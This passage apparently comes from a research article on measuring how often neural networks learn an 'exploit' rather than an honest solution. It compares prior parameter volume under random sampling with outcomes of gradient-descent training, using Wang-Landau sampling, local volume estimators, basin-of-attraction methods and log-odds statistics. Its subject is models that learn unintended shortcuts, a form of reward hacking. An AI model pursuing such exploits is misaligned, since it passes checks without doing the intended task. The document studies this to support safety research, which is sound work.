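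Training error alone can't distinguish an exploit from an honest solution that scores the same. Pakman and colleagues estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with which a network gets A training images and Q test images right. Every weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so the number of possible settings is finite.

The program begins by assuming that all pairs are equally common. At each step it flips a few randomly chosen weights and computes the new pair (A′, Q′). It accepts the change with probability

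$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

using its current estimates of g. A move to a pair that looks rarer always goes through. A move to a pair that looks a thousand times more common goes through once in a thousand tries. The program then multiplies the estimate for wherever it now is by a factor f, which starts at about 2.72. The longer the walk stays in one place, the more common that place looks, and the more readily the walk leaves.

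If g were exactly right, the walk would spend equal time at every pair, so the program also counts its visits to each pair. It treats the histogram of visits as flat once the least-visited pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits. It then clears the histogram, replaces f with its square root and continues with smaller corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped when the logarithm of f had fallen to 2^-17, which takes 17 rounds.

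One walk takes too long to cover a wide range, so the researchers used a version called replica exchange, which divides the range into overlapping pieces and runs a separate walk in each. The walks occasionally swap networks. At the end, the researchers shifted the pieces of the log g curve up or down until they matched as closely as possible where they overlapped.

This is still slow because the program has to test the network on the full training set and 10,000 test images after every proposed change. The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and the researchers covered only those with at most five training mistakes and test accuracy within a window ten percentage points wide. With 300 or 600 training images, each walk took between 412 million and 969 million steps, and the runs lasted from 274 to 645 hours. The results give only the relative sizes of the groups, which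 is enough to calculate the odds of an exploit versus an honest solution.

The second axis can be something other than test accuracy. *Smallest Neural Network to Learn the Ising Criticality* (2018) uses a two-axis version to count the states of a simple model of a magnet by energy and magnetisation. For exploits, the natural choice is the number of probe inputs on which the network gives the exploit's answer.

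In the Boolean task, let A be the number of correct answers on the 96 inputs where the two solutions agree, and let B be the number of the 32 probes answered with a 1. The honest solution has A = 96 and B = 0, while the exploit has A = 96 and B = 32. No other function shares either pair of values. The log-odds of exploit to honest under random sampling are therefore

$$\ln g(96, 32) - \ln g(96, 0)$$

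The grid has only 3,201 pairs of values, and each step uses 128 short inputs instead of more than 10,000 images. A looser definition of the exploit only requires summing over a few neighbouring pairs.

The method could also work with continuous weights. The program could replace a few weights with new draws from the prior instead of flipping signs, and keep the same rule for accepting a change. g would then measure prior probability instead of the number of settings. Pakman and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who have already estimated such densities with a related method based on molecular dynamics.

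A walk can produce a flat histogram without reaching every kind of exploit. Two distant regions of parameter space can have the same A and B, so the histogram can be flat even if the walk enters only one of them. The estimate will then leave out the other region. One precaution is to start some walks from trained exploits and others from trained honest solutions, then check that they all give the same curve.

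### The volume around a trained network

None of these methods comes close to working for a language model. The alternative is to measure the local volume around a network that has already learned the exploit. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, introduced the basic estimator. It runs the straight-line search described earlier in random directions, stopping where the loss passes a threshold. If the distances in K random directions are r₁ to r_K and the network has n parameters, the estimated volume is

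$$V \approx V_{\text{ball}} \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i^{\,n}$$

where V_ball is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Fan and colleagues used 500 directions and tested the network about 100 times along each. Scherlis and Belrose instead find the edge with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that must contain it, and mostly use 100 directions.

The sum is hard to estimate because each distance is raised to the power n. In a network with 4,810 parameters, like the smallest one that Scherlis and Belrose tested, a direction that goes 1% farther than another contributes about 6 × 10^20 times as much to the sum. The longest direction in the sample therefore accounts for almost all of the result, and the directions that contribute most are so rare that a sample nearly always misses them.

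For example, take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A ball of the same volume has a radius of about 3.16, but a line from the center in a typical random direction leaves the ellipsoid at a distance of about 1.41, because the short axes limit how far it can go. Using that distance to estimate the volume makes the estimate too low by a factor of about 10^352.

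The estimator would give the correct volume if averaged over infinitely many repetitions. Scherlis and Belrose explain the shortfall as a Jensen gap. The average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and the difference grows with the spread of the values. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gap is σ²/2. In their networks, σ is on the order of the number of parameters. They conclude that the basic estimate is very likely millions of orders of magnitude too low.

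Their remedy is to look more often in flat directions, where the network can move far before its behaviour changes. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P to get v, measure the distance r along v, and replace rⁿ in the sum with

$$\frac{r^n}{|v|^n}$$

Here |v| is the length of v, and dividing by its nth power corrects for sampling some directions more often than others. This is called importance sampling. P must have a determinant of 1, so that it stretches some directions and shrinks others without changing volume. With the ideal P, every direction gives the exact volume of an ellipsoid.

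Choosing P is partly trial and error. In theory, the curvature of the loss or of the behaviour along each direction should be a good guide. But on the small network, a P built from the full matrix of curvatures was hardly better than none, while one built only from its diagonal entries helped a lot, which surprised Scherlis and Belrose. For large networks they use the running averages of each parameter's squared gradient that the Adam optimiser already keeps. These worked about as well as the diagonal entries.

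When two versions of the estimator give different volumes for the same network, the larger is almost certainly the more accurate. The estimator almost never gives a volume that is far too high, since the chance of overshooting by a factor of 10^m is at most 10^-m.

This guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons between two networks. If the estimate for the exploit is too low by 1,000 orders of magnitude and the one for the honest solution by 2,000, the exploit will look too large relative to the honest solution, and may wrongly appear larger. Scherlis and Belrose worry that a sophisticated P could favour one network over another, so they always report the basic estimate as well. They don't know how close their improved estimates are to the true values, and suggest checking them with a slower method that moves through the region by noisy gradient steps.

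Scherlis and Belrose also moved the edge of the region from where the loss gets too high, which Huang and colleagues used, to where the network's behaviour has changed too much. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to each possible answer. The divergence is zero at the starting network, needs no correct labels, and gives a more compact region. Their usual cutoff is an average of 0.01 nats, a very small change.

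This change is essential for exploits. When an exploit and the honest solution have the same training loss, a region defined by that loss could extend from the exploit into the honest solution, or include networks that do something else on the probes. A region defined by KL divergence separates the exploit from these other networks, but only if the inputs used to measure the divergence include the probes.

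The volume depends strongly on the cutoff. In Pythia 31M, the small language model, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2, so raising the cutoff tenfold multiplies the volume by about 10^(n/2). If both solutions follow this rule in the same architecture, the factor cancels in the ratio of their volumes. The matrix taken from Adam made the estimates worse at high cutoffs, and rounding errors spoiled the search for the edge in an image network at a cutoff of 10^-6.

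Even a perfect measurement of one region leaves out the exploit's other regions. Some of these are exact copies, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, gives the same function at a different point in parameter space. A network with two hidden layers of 40 units has up to (40!)², or about 7 × 10^95, such arrangements. The number of arrangements cancels in the odds if the exploit and the honest solution have the same number.

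Other regions may contain different mechanisms for the same exploit, or different versions of it, and there is no reason to expect the numbers of these regions to cancel. Adding up the volumes around many trained exploits would not give the right total, because training may never reach some regions and the ones it reaches may overlap. The volume around one trained exploit is therefore at best a lower bound on the prior volume of the whole class.

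### Choices that change the answer

The share of exploits under random sampling depends on the distribution of the parameters. The two-weight network shows how much this can matter. Working out its share of exploits for three distributions, among networks that fit the training data, gives:

| Distribution of each weight | Exploits when c = 3 | Exploits when c = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve | 79.5% | 20.5% |
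| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Either −1 or 1 | 100% | 0% |

If each weight can only be −1 or 1, w₁ and w₂ have the same magnitude, so the input with the larger scale always has the larger effect on the output. Results from binary networks, such as those of Pakman and colleagues, may therefore not apply to the same task with continuous weights.

The share of exploits also depends on the relative widths of the bell curves. At c = 1, it is 50% if both weights come from the same bell curve. If the curve for w₂ is three times as wide as the one for w₁, the share rises to 79.5%, the same as for c = 3 when both weights come from the same curve.

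In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number rescales the outputs without changing the classification, so widening the distribution of a layer's weights in this way has no effect. Peleg and Hein note that Guess and Check is therefore unaffected by the scale of each layer. They also found similar average test accuracy whether they drew the weights from uniform distributions or from a bell curve. When a network has offsets, however, the width of their distribution relative to that of the weights can change the result. Mingard and colleagues set the initial offsets to zero when training their fully connected networks but gave them a small random spread in the Gaussian-process calculation.

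They also cite evidence that, for ReLU networks, the choice among reasonable parameter distributions has little effect on P(f). But P(f) ranges over dozens of orders of magnitude, and a tenfold change is small on that scale. If an exploit and an honest solution were equally likely, a tenfold change in the probability of just one of them would make the odds 10 to 1.

Huang and colleagues raised another problem with local volume, asking how to define it correctly when rescaling the parameters leaves a network's outputs unchanged. Fan and colleagues studied a model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so that only the product of the weights matters. They proved that the local volume is the same for every pair of weights with the same product, such as w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1/3, but left open whether this holds in larger networks.

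Rescaling doesn't preserve volume in general. Their example does because it stretches one parameter by the same factor as it shrinks the other. In the seven-input network, each unit in the first hidden layer has seven incoming weights, one offset and 40 outgoing weights. Doubling the first eight numbers and halving the other 40 multiplies the volume of the surrounding region by 2^8 and divides it by 2^40. The region becomes about four billion times smaller, even though the network's outputs stay the same. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring each step relative to the size of the weights in its layer.

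Volume can also be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels were never used in their set of digit images, so the weights attached to those pixels could grow without limit and have no effect. They avoid this problem by counting each point in proportion to its probability under the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. Points with very large weights then contribute almost nothing, and the result is a probability.

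Rescaled networks can still differ in probability density. In the model of Fan and colleagues, if each weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the point (3, 1/3) has a density 35 times lower than (1, 1). Two trained networks that compute the same function can therefore have different local volumes just because one has less evenly balanced weights. Guess and Check avoids this problem because it counts every version of a function that it draws.

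For a comparison with training, the best choice is to sample random parameters from the distribution used to initialize training. With any other distribution, a difference between how often random parameters and trained ones give a solution could be due entirely to that choice.

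## Counting where training ends and comparing the two frequencies

Estimating the training frequency takes no special mathematics, because the researcher can simply train many networks and count. But the result depends on more choices than the random-sampling count does. For the Boolean task with the flag, the procedure is:

1. Draw the starting parameters from the same distribution as the random draws.
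2. Train on a fixed training set until the network meets a stopping rule chosen in advance.
3. Run the trained network on the probe inputs and classify it as an exploit, an honest solution or something else, using the same criteria as for the random draws.
4. Repeat with a new random seed, ideally thousands of times.

The seed sets both the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Because that order is random, the same starting point can lead to an exploit in one run and an honest solution in another, so the basin of attraction has no sharp edge. *Monte Carlo sampling for stochastic weight functions* (Frenkel, Schrenk and Martiniani, 2016) deals with the same problem in physics by counting each starting point towards a solution in proportion to the probability that a run from there ends at it. The factor q in the definition of P_OPT applies the same weighting.

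One run per starting point is enough to estimate a basin's volume. Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, point out that estimating the volume by sampling runs takes the same amount of computation for a blurred basin as for a sharp one. Repeating runs from a few starting points is still useful, because it shows how much of the outcome the start alone determines.

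### What each training choice does

Stopping when the error first reaches zero records the first solution that training reaches. As in the two-weight network, starting points that already fit the data never move. They were half of all starts in that network, but might be only about one in a thousand in the Boolean tie case.

Training past zero error can give a different answer. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, treat this as a move between two solutions that both fit the training data. They rank the solutions by the local learning coefficient (LLC, or λ). The volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of a solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a lower λ means more volume. For two equally good solutions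 and a large number n of training examples, the theory predicts that a difference of d in λ multiplies the posterior odds of the lower-λ solution by about n^d. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, that is a factor of a million. The LLC does not predict when training will move to the favoured solution, though, so counts made before and after the move could give opposite answers.

A researcher can bound the bias from discarding failed runs. Suppose 12,000 runs produce 2,000 exploits, 8,000 honest solutions and 2,000 failures. Discarding the failures gives exploit-to-honest odds of 1 to 4. The odds would be 1 to 5 if every failed run would eventually have reached an honest solution, and 1 to 2 if every one would have reached an exploit. Training some of the failed runs for longer would narrow that range.

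Batch size and learning rate control how noisy and how large the steps are, and can partly offset each other. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam and cross-entropy loss, average test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch grew from 32 to 512 images, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared loss, larger batches lowered the error instead. Squared loss also lets the weights stop changing once the outputs reach their targets, unlike the logistic loss in the two-weight example.

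Optimisers meant to go straight downhill can still end in different places from the same starting point. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, simulated soft disks crowded into a box, which settle into one of many jammed arrangements. They used an accurate equation solver to trace the true steepest-descent path, called gradient flow, and compared it with faster, widely used optimisers. With more than about 64 disks, the fast optimisers practically never reached the same arrangement as gradient flow. For exploits, the basins that matter are those of the optimiser developers use, so it is not an error for that optimiser to end somewhere gradient flow would not. But a result for gradient flow may not hold for Adam.

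### Basins of attraction in physics

The disks' energy is the equivalent of a network's loss, and their basins of attraction fill the whole space of starting positions. "Basin volume" in physics therefore corresponds to the training frequency, but Mingard and colleagues use the term for prior probability.

Physicists also distinguish between counting each solution once and weighting it by the size of its basin. Ballard and colleagues found 162 minima in the loss of a small network with three hidden units, and 19,045 with six. Suppose 900 of a network's 1,000 minima are exploits, but 80% of training runs end at one of the other 100. Then exploits make up 90% of the minima but only 20% of the trained networks.

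The two counts agree only if the average basin is the same size in both groups. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*, tested a stronger claim, a proposal from the 1980s that all jammed packings of grains are equally likely. They compared two entropies:

$$S_B = \ln \Omega, \qquad S_G = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here Ω is the number of packings and p_i is the probability of packing i, which is proportional to its basin volume. Both formulas leave out a constant that cancels in the comparison. The entropies are equal only if all the probabilities are equal. With four packings of probability 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, S_B is 1.39 but S_G is 0.94, as if there were about 2.6 equally likely packings. In simulations of 64 disks, the two entropies converged as the density fell to the point where the packing comes loose, but differed at higher densities.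 A counting argument that gives every exploit the same weight needs a similar assumption of equal probability, and there is no obvious reason for this to hold in neural networks.

Ω, the number of basins, is far too large to count directly. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (Casiulis and Martiniani, 2022) explains that Ω equals the total volume divided by the average basin volume, so it can be estimated from a sample of basins. The sample needs a correction because random starts find large basins more often than small ones.

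In small systems, one can measure a basin by the share of random starts that end in it. *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids* (2011) does this and also calculates each basin's volume separately. The separate calculation could help with an exploit too rare to turn up in training runs. In the version that Casiulis and Martiniani describe, a random walk starts at the solution r₀ and can only move to points inside its basin Γ. A spring of stiffness k pulls it back, and the weighted volume is

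$$v_k = \int_\Gamma e^{-\frac{1}{2}k|r - r_0|^2}\, dr$$

With a very stiff spring, the walk never reaches the edge and the integral has a known value. The researcher then loosens the spring in stages, estimates the ratio by which the volume grows at each stage, and multiplies these ratios. For a network, the last stage would weight points by the distribution of starting parameters.

This walk has to start from an example of the exploit, which could come from random sampling or from training on labels that favour it. Each proposed step then requires a full training run to check whether the new point is still in the basin. Frenkel and colleagues show that one run per proposal is enough when training is random. If the step is accepted whenever that run ends at the solution, the walk visits points in proportion to their probability of leading there.

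Nudging a trained exploit and checking whether further training restores it would take less compute, but it measures only the part of the basin near the solution. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved that this can be misleading for a ring of n oscillators, each linked to its two neighbours. The largest ball that fits inside the basin around the state in which all the oscillators move in step has a radius of about 2.2, however many oscillators there are. But for large n, nearly all of the basin lies at a distance of about 1.8√n from that state, or about 26 for 200 oscillators. In an earlier study of a similar ring, sampling near each state gave the wrong formula for how basin sizes vary. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with tentacles*, traced the mistake to long, thin extensions that hold almost all the volume.

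Packings show the same problem. *Calculations of the Structure of Basin Volumes for Mechanically Stable Packings* (Ashwin, Blawzdziewicz and colleagues, 2011) found that, for systems of six disks, the volume of the core around a packing was only very weakly related to how often the packing occurred, with scatter of more than 20 orders of magnitude. However, *Rare but stable* (2026) reports that basins do end at their core in a model where every unit interacts with all the others. It isn't clear which case applies to neural networks, so the count should use fresh random starts.

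### The log-odds gap

Let T_X and T_H be the numbers of exploits and honest solutions among the trained networks, and R_X and R_H the numbers among the random draws that pass. The log-odds gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{T_X}{T_H} - \ln\frac{R_X}{R_H}$$

Suppose random sampling yields 400 exploits and 3,600 honest solutions, while training yields 2,000 and 8,000. The odds of exploit to honest are 1 to 9 under random sampling and 1 to 4 under training. The gap in log odds is −1.39 − (−2.20) = 0.81, and e^0.81 is 2.25, so the odds of an exploit are 2.25 times as high under training as under random sampling.

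The difference between the two percentages would be a worse measure. The odds roughly double when a frequency rises from 10% to 20% or from 0.1% to 0.2%, but the difference is 10 percentage points in the first case and only 0.1 in the second.

If the four counts are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their reciprocals:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{3600} + \frac{1}{2000} + \frac{1}{8000}} \approx 0.058$$

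The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.70 to 0.93. Training therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.0 to 2.5.

The smallest count contributes the most variance. Here, the 400 randomly drawn exploits contribute almost three quarters of it, so training ten times as many networks would only reduce the standard error to 0.053. Taking four times as many random draws would reduce it to 0.036, and a random draw usually takes much less compute than training a network. If the prior odds come from a method such as Wang-Landau sampling, the squared standard error from repeated estimates should replace the first two terms.

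The formula fails when a count is zero. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) had a similar problem when estimating how often a disturbed network recovers. When all or none of a node's 200 simulated runs recovered, the usual formula gave a standard error of zero, so the paper used a correction that in effect adds a few imaginary successes and failures. For the log-odds gap, a common fix is to add one half to each count. The upper limit of 3/N, used earlier for random draws, also works here. If all of 10,000 training runs ended in honest solutions, the odds of training ending in an exploit would probably be at least 370 times lower than the odds of 1 to 9 under random sampling.

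The interval accounts only for sampling error. In the earlier example, it ran from 2.0 to 2.5, but allowing for the 2,000 failed runs, the true factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5. The gap also leaves out networks that are neither exploits nor honest solutions, so a researcher should report their share under both methods.

### From one task to many

A gap of 0.81 on one task has at least two explanations. Gradient descent might multiply the odds of any exploit by 2.25, or it might pull all odds towards even, whichever solution is the exploit. If random sampling favours the exploit by 9 to 1 on a second task, the odds after training would be about 20 to 1 under the first explanation but only 4 to 1 under the second.

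To tell such explanations apart, the researcher can plot the log-odds of an exploit under training against the log-odds under random sampling for many tasks, and fit a line. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean that training finds exploits in proportion to their prior volume. The table gives the percentage of trained networks that would be exploits under four lines.

| Line | Prior share 10% | Prior share 50% | Prior share 90% |
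|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, intercept 0 (proportional) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Slope 1, intercept 0.81 (bias towards exploits) | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| Slope 0.63, intercept 0 (pull towards even odds) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Slope 1.5, intercept 0 (exaggerates the prior) | 4% | 50% | 96% |

A negative intercept would mean a bias against exploits. In the two-weight network, stopping training when the error reaches zero gives a slope of about 0.45 between c = 1/3 and c = 3, while training forever makes the slope infinite.

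In the tie case, swapping the labels "honest" and "exploit" only reverses the sign of both log-odds, so including every pair of functions with both labellings would force the intercept to zero. A real intercept can only come from properties that exploits tend to share, such as relying on a single strong input. Plotting the gap against each suspected property can test whether the gap rises or falls with it. Martiniani and colleagues did a similar check on their packings by plotting the logarithm of basin volume against the logarithm of pressure, where equal probability requires a slope of zero.

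Errors in the prior log-odds make the fitted line too flat. If the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 2 across tasks and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, a true slope of 1 will look like 0.8. The fit should allow for errors on both axes. It should also keep tasks in which one method found no exploits, entering them as limits instead of points, because dropping them would remove the most extreme cases.

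Even a perfect fit would apply only to class totals. Suppose 400 of 4,000 random draws are exploits, 390 of them version A and ten version B. Training then gives 1,000 exploits in 10,000 runs, but 50 are version A and 950 are version B. The share of exploits is 10% both times, yet training has changed the odds between the two versions by a factor of 741. If only version B did any harm, the class total would hide the increase in harmful exploits. The looser definition of the exploit in the Boolean task covers more than 2,000 functions, so training could change the odds among them without changing their total. Something similar happened with the disks, where the fast optimisers sent nearly every start to the wrong arrangement, but the resulting error in average energy grew more slowly than the number of disks.

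### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap could arise on the way to a solution or after training has reached one. If the main count stops training when the error first reaches zero, any gap must arise on the way. Otherwise, the researcher can check by training the random draws that already fit. If training left the random-sampling distribution unchanged, as many honest solutions would become exploits as exploits would become honest. Suppose instead that 10% of the 3,600 honest solutions become exploits and 5% of the 400 exploits become honest. With 360 switches one way and 20 the other, the share of exploits rises from 10% to 18.5%. Most of the gap in the example above, where training gave 20%, could then come from changes in networks that already fit.

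Another control is to change the scale of the starting weights. In a ReLU network without offsets, this doesn't affect the random-sampling share, so any change in the training share must come from training. A network with large starting weights can often fit the data while its hidden units barely change, which researchers call lazy learning. It usually has to build new features if the weights start small. If the gap between the two shares disappears at large scales, feature learning is a likely cause of the gap. Scaling the weights also changes the size of the gradients, so the test needs several learning rates.

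A researcher can isolate the effect of step size by training from the same starting points with smaller and smaller steps until the outcomes stop changing. Suryadevara and colleagues set the precision of their reference solver in much the same way.

The last control replaces SGD with a method designed to sample from a posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step:

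$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\, g_t + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t$$

Here ε is the step size, η_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and g_t is a small-batch estimate of the gradient of the log posterior. If the share of exploits under SGLD matches the share under random sampling, but the share under SGD does not, the cause lies in how SGD moves. SGLD usually samples from a posterior based on the training loss, while Guess and Check accepts any draw that gets every answer right. To make the targets match, the researcher can instead weight each random draw by e to the power of minus its total loss.

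SGLD may also fail to reach its target distribution. Scherlis and Belrose note that it samples the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing convergence proofs rely on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. They found that such samplers can still measure the region around one solution fairly well, and that a version with RMSProp-style step sizes did best. That doesn't help much here, because the sampler has to divide its time between exploits and honest solutions in the right proportions. On a small task, the precaution suggested for Wang-Landau walks works here too. If runs started from exploits and runs started from honest solutions end with different shares of exploits, the sampler hasn't run for long enough.

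We also can't treat ordinary gradient descent as the zero-noise limit of SGLD. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the running time goes to infinity. A run without noise can stay forever at the first solution it reaches, but with any noise and unlimited time it would eventually leave and visit the others. A fair control would therefore run SGLD twice from the same starting points, once for as many steps as SGD and once for much longer. If the short runs match SGD and the long runs match random sampling, the gap exists because training stops while the result still depends on the starting point.

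## How well prior volume predicts training on ordinary tasks

Several groups have compared random sampling with gradient descent on ordinary tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. The first experiments found that the two agreed closely, but later ones found large gaps in some settings. Researchers still disagree about how much of what networks learn comes from the prior alone.

### Close agreement in early tests

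Valle Pérez and colleagues ran an early test on their seven-input Boolean network. They trained the network to reproduce a target function on 118 of the 128 possible inputs. Its outputs on the other ten were unconstrained, so 1,024 (2^10) functions fit each training set. They compared how often training found each function with the function's probability under random sampling, which they estimated with a Gaussian process. Both figures were averaged over a sample of training sets.

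The two sets of probabilities matched well, with some scatter, both for Adam and for the variant of SGD that concentrates on hard examples. The researchers called the evidence promising but said the question needed much more work.

One reason for caution is that the match was good when the random parameters were assumed to have a wide distribution, but significantly worse for a narrower one. Yet the researchers measured the weights of trained networks and found a variance about ten times smaller than they had assumed in their other experiments. They suggest this might mean that SGD favours good solutions more strongly than random sampling does.

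Averaging over training sets also creates some of the correlation. A function that differs from the target on three inputs can fit a training set only if all three are among the ten unused inputs, which happens for about one training set in 2,800. For every other training set, both methods give the function a probability of zero. Functions that differ a lot from the target therefore get low averages under both methods, however gradient descent behaves.

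Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single training set in each comparison. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd from 10,000 images in the standard MNIST collection. They defined a function by the labels it gives 100 test images, so about 1.3 × 10^30 possible functions fit the training data. They trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the matching Gaussian process.

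The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the random samples mislabelled 1.61%. The two methods found 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability for both methods. The two methods' probabilities for these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. A factor of ten is small compared with the full range, since the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^-30.

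The researchers found similar correlations for other optimisers, for convolutional networks that classified images of clothing, and for networks that classified film reviews or radar signals. When they added max-pooling to the architecture, which keeps only the strongest signal from each small patch of an image, the most accurate function they had found became more probable under both training and random sampling. The two probabilities also agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

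Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process. But functions that never appeared in ten million samples from it made up 34% of the probability under SGD and 22% under the Gaussian process. They suspect that the infinitely small steps may be responsible. These results show that two methods can have nearly the same average error but differ greatly in how often they produce particular functions. Most of the later studies compare only average accuracy, which may not reveal differences in how often methods find exploits.

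### What the image experiment could miss

A million training runs can't measure probabilities much below one in a million. For functions with many errors, Mingard and colleagues estimated probabilities under random sampling, which ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They could only conjecture that training follows the same pattern.

There is a hint that prior volume might not predict how often training finds rare functions. About 23,000 of the million training runs ended at functions outside the shared set, compared with about 400 of the million random samples. Training therefore reached functions that are rare under random sampling much more often than sampling did. If gradient descent strongly favoured an exploit with a small prior volume, the exploit would be among these functions.

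The Gaussian process also assumes infinitely wide networks, while the trained networks were finite. A difference between the two frequencies could therefore come from either the training or the approximation, and the two effects could also cancel out and make the frequencies look equal. Running Guess and Check on the same finite network would separate the two effects, but it is far too slow for 10,000 training images.

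A bigger problem with applying this result to exploits is that the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Suppose some networks had learned to answer "odd" whenever a small mark appears in the corner of an image. If none of the images has such a mark, these networks give the same answers as networks that learned the intended task, and the experiment counts them as the same function. The two frequencies would match just as well if training produced ten times as many mark-following networks as random sampling did.

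The 913 shared functions also provide less evidence than 913 independent matches would. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of getting two particular images wrong was close to the product of the two separate probabilities. Ten hard images that a network may get right or wrong are enough to produce 1,024 functions. If training and random sampling have similar error rates on each image, they will also agree on most of these functions.

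Exploits are different because a single rule determines the answers to all the probe inputs. In the Boolean task with the flag, a network that has learned "first bit or flag" gets all 32 probes wrong, so the probability of that outcome is not the product of 32 small error rates. Even if the two methods agree on how hard individual images are, they may still disagree on how often a network learns such a rule.

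### The dispute over the volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models without gradients. They used Guess and Check, as well as Pattern Search, an optimiser that tries out changes to the parameters. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this and argued that any bias of SGD is secondary.

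Peleg and Hein replied that the comparison had disadvantaged SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Such a network produces large outputs, so its loss is already tiny once it classifies every training example correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stalls while the boundary between the classes is still close to the training images.

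To test this, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks each from SGD and Guess and Check, all of which perfectly classified 16 images of 0s and 7s. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same. SGD had therefore looked like random sampling with the large weights only because it had barely moved after fitting the data.

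They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These already fit the training data, so further training would leave their average accuracy unchanged if it preserved the random-sampling distribution. Instead, accuracy improved in almost every case, and the results looked no different from those of ordinary training runs. At least part of the gap therefore arises after a network fits the data. This is the same check proposed above for exploits, and it would be easy to repeat with a set of probe inputs.

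Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training as soon as it reached zero error, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data. That difference can't fully explain their opposite conclusions, because when Mingard and colleagues trained with the Adagrad optimiser for 64 more passes after reaching zero error, the probabilities still agreed well. Mingard and colleagues' training set was also more than 300 times larger than Peleg and Hein's largest, which had 32 images.

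The effects of network size are also hard to reconcile. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD's accuracy but made almost no difference to Guess and Check's. Adding layers lowered Guess and Check's accuracy and either lowered SGD's or left it unchanged. They attributed the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

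Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, in matrix factorisation, the accuracy of Guess and Check falls to chance as the network gets wider. In this task, a network multiplies several weight matrices together and has to reproduce a target matrix from partial information.

A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose the target is a two-by-two matrix in which every entry is 1, and the network sees only three of the entries. A network with two layers and d hidden units computes

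$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{ik}v_{kj}$$

where u and v are the random weights of the two layers. With one hidden unit, the two rows of M are always multiples of each other. Any draw that gets the three visible entries right must therefore get the fourth right too. With a very large number of hidden units, each entry is the sum of many random terms, and the four entries become independent of one another. Fitting three of them then says nothing about the fourth, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

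Alexander and colleagues also proved that Guess and Check gets better with depth in this setting. The product of many random matrices tends to have rows that are nearly multiples of each other, which helps if the target has the same simple structure. This is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein measured on images. A researcher who compares exploit frequencies on one small network should therefore vary its width and depth before expecting the result to apply to other networks.

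Other experiments support the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used Wang-Landau sampling on a small network that had to separate two classes of points arranged in spirals. Among networks with no training errors, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy, and their accuracy increased with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025). They estimated the volume of parameter space with each combination of training loss and test performance, and called the logarithm of this volume the entropy.

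Across four kinds of task, the networks that filled the most volume at low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD and similar methods. In the version published in 2026, the researchers report that this advantage was larger in narrower networks and, in one example, disappeared once the network was wide enough.

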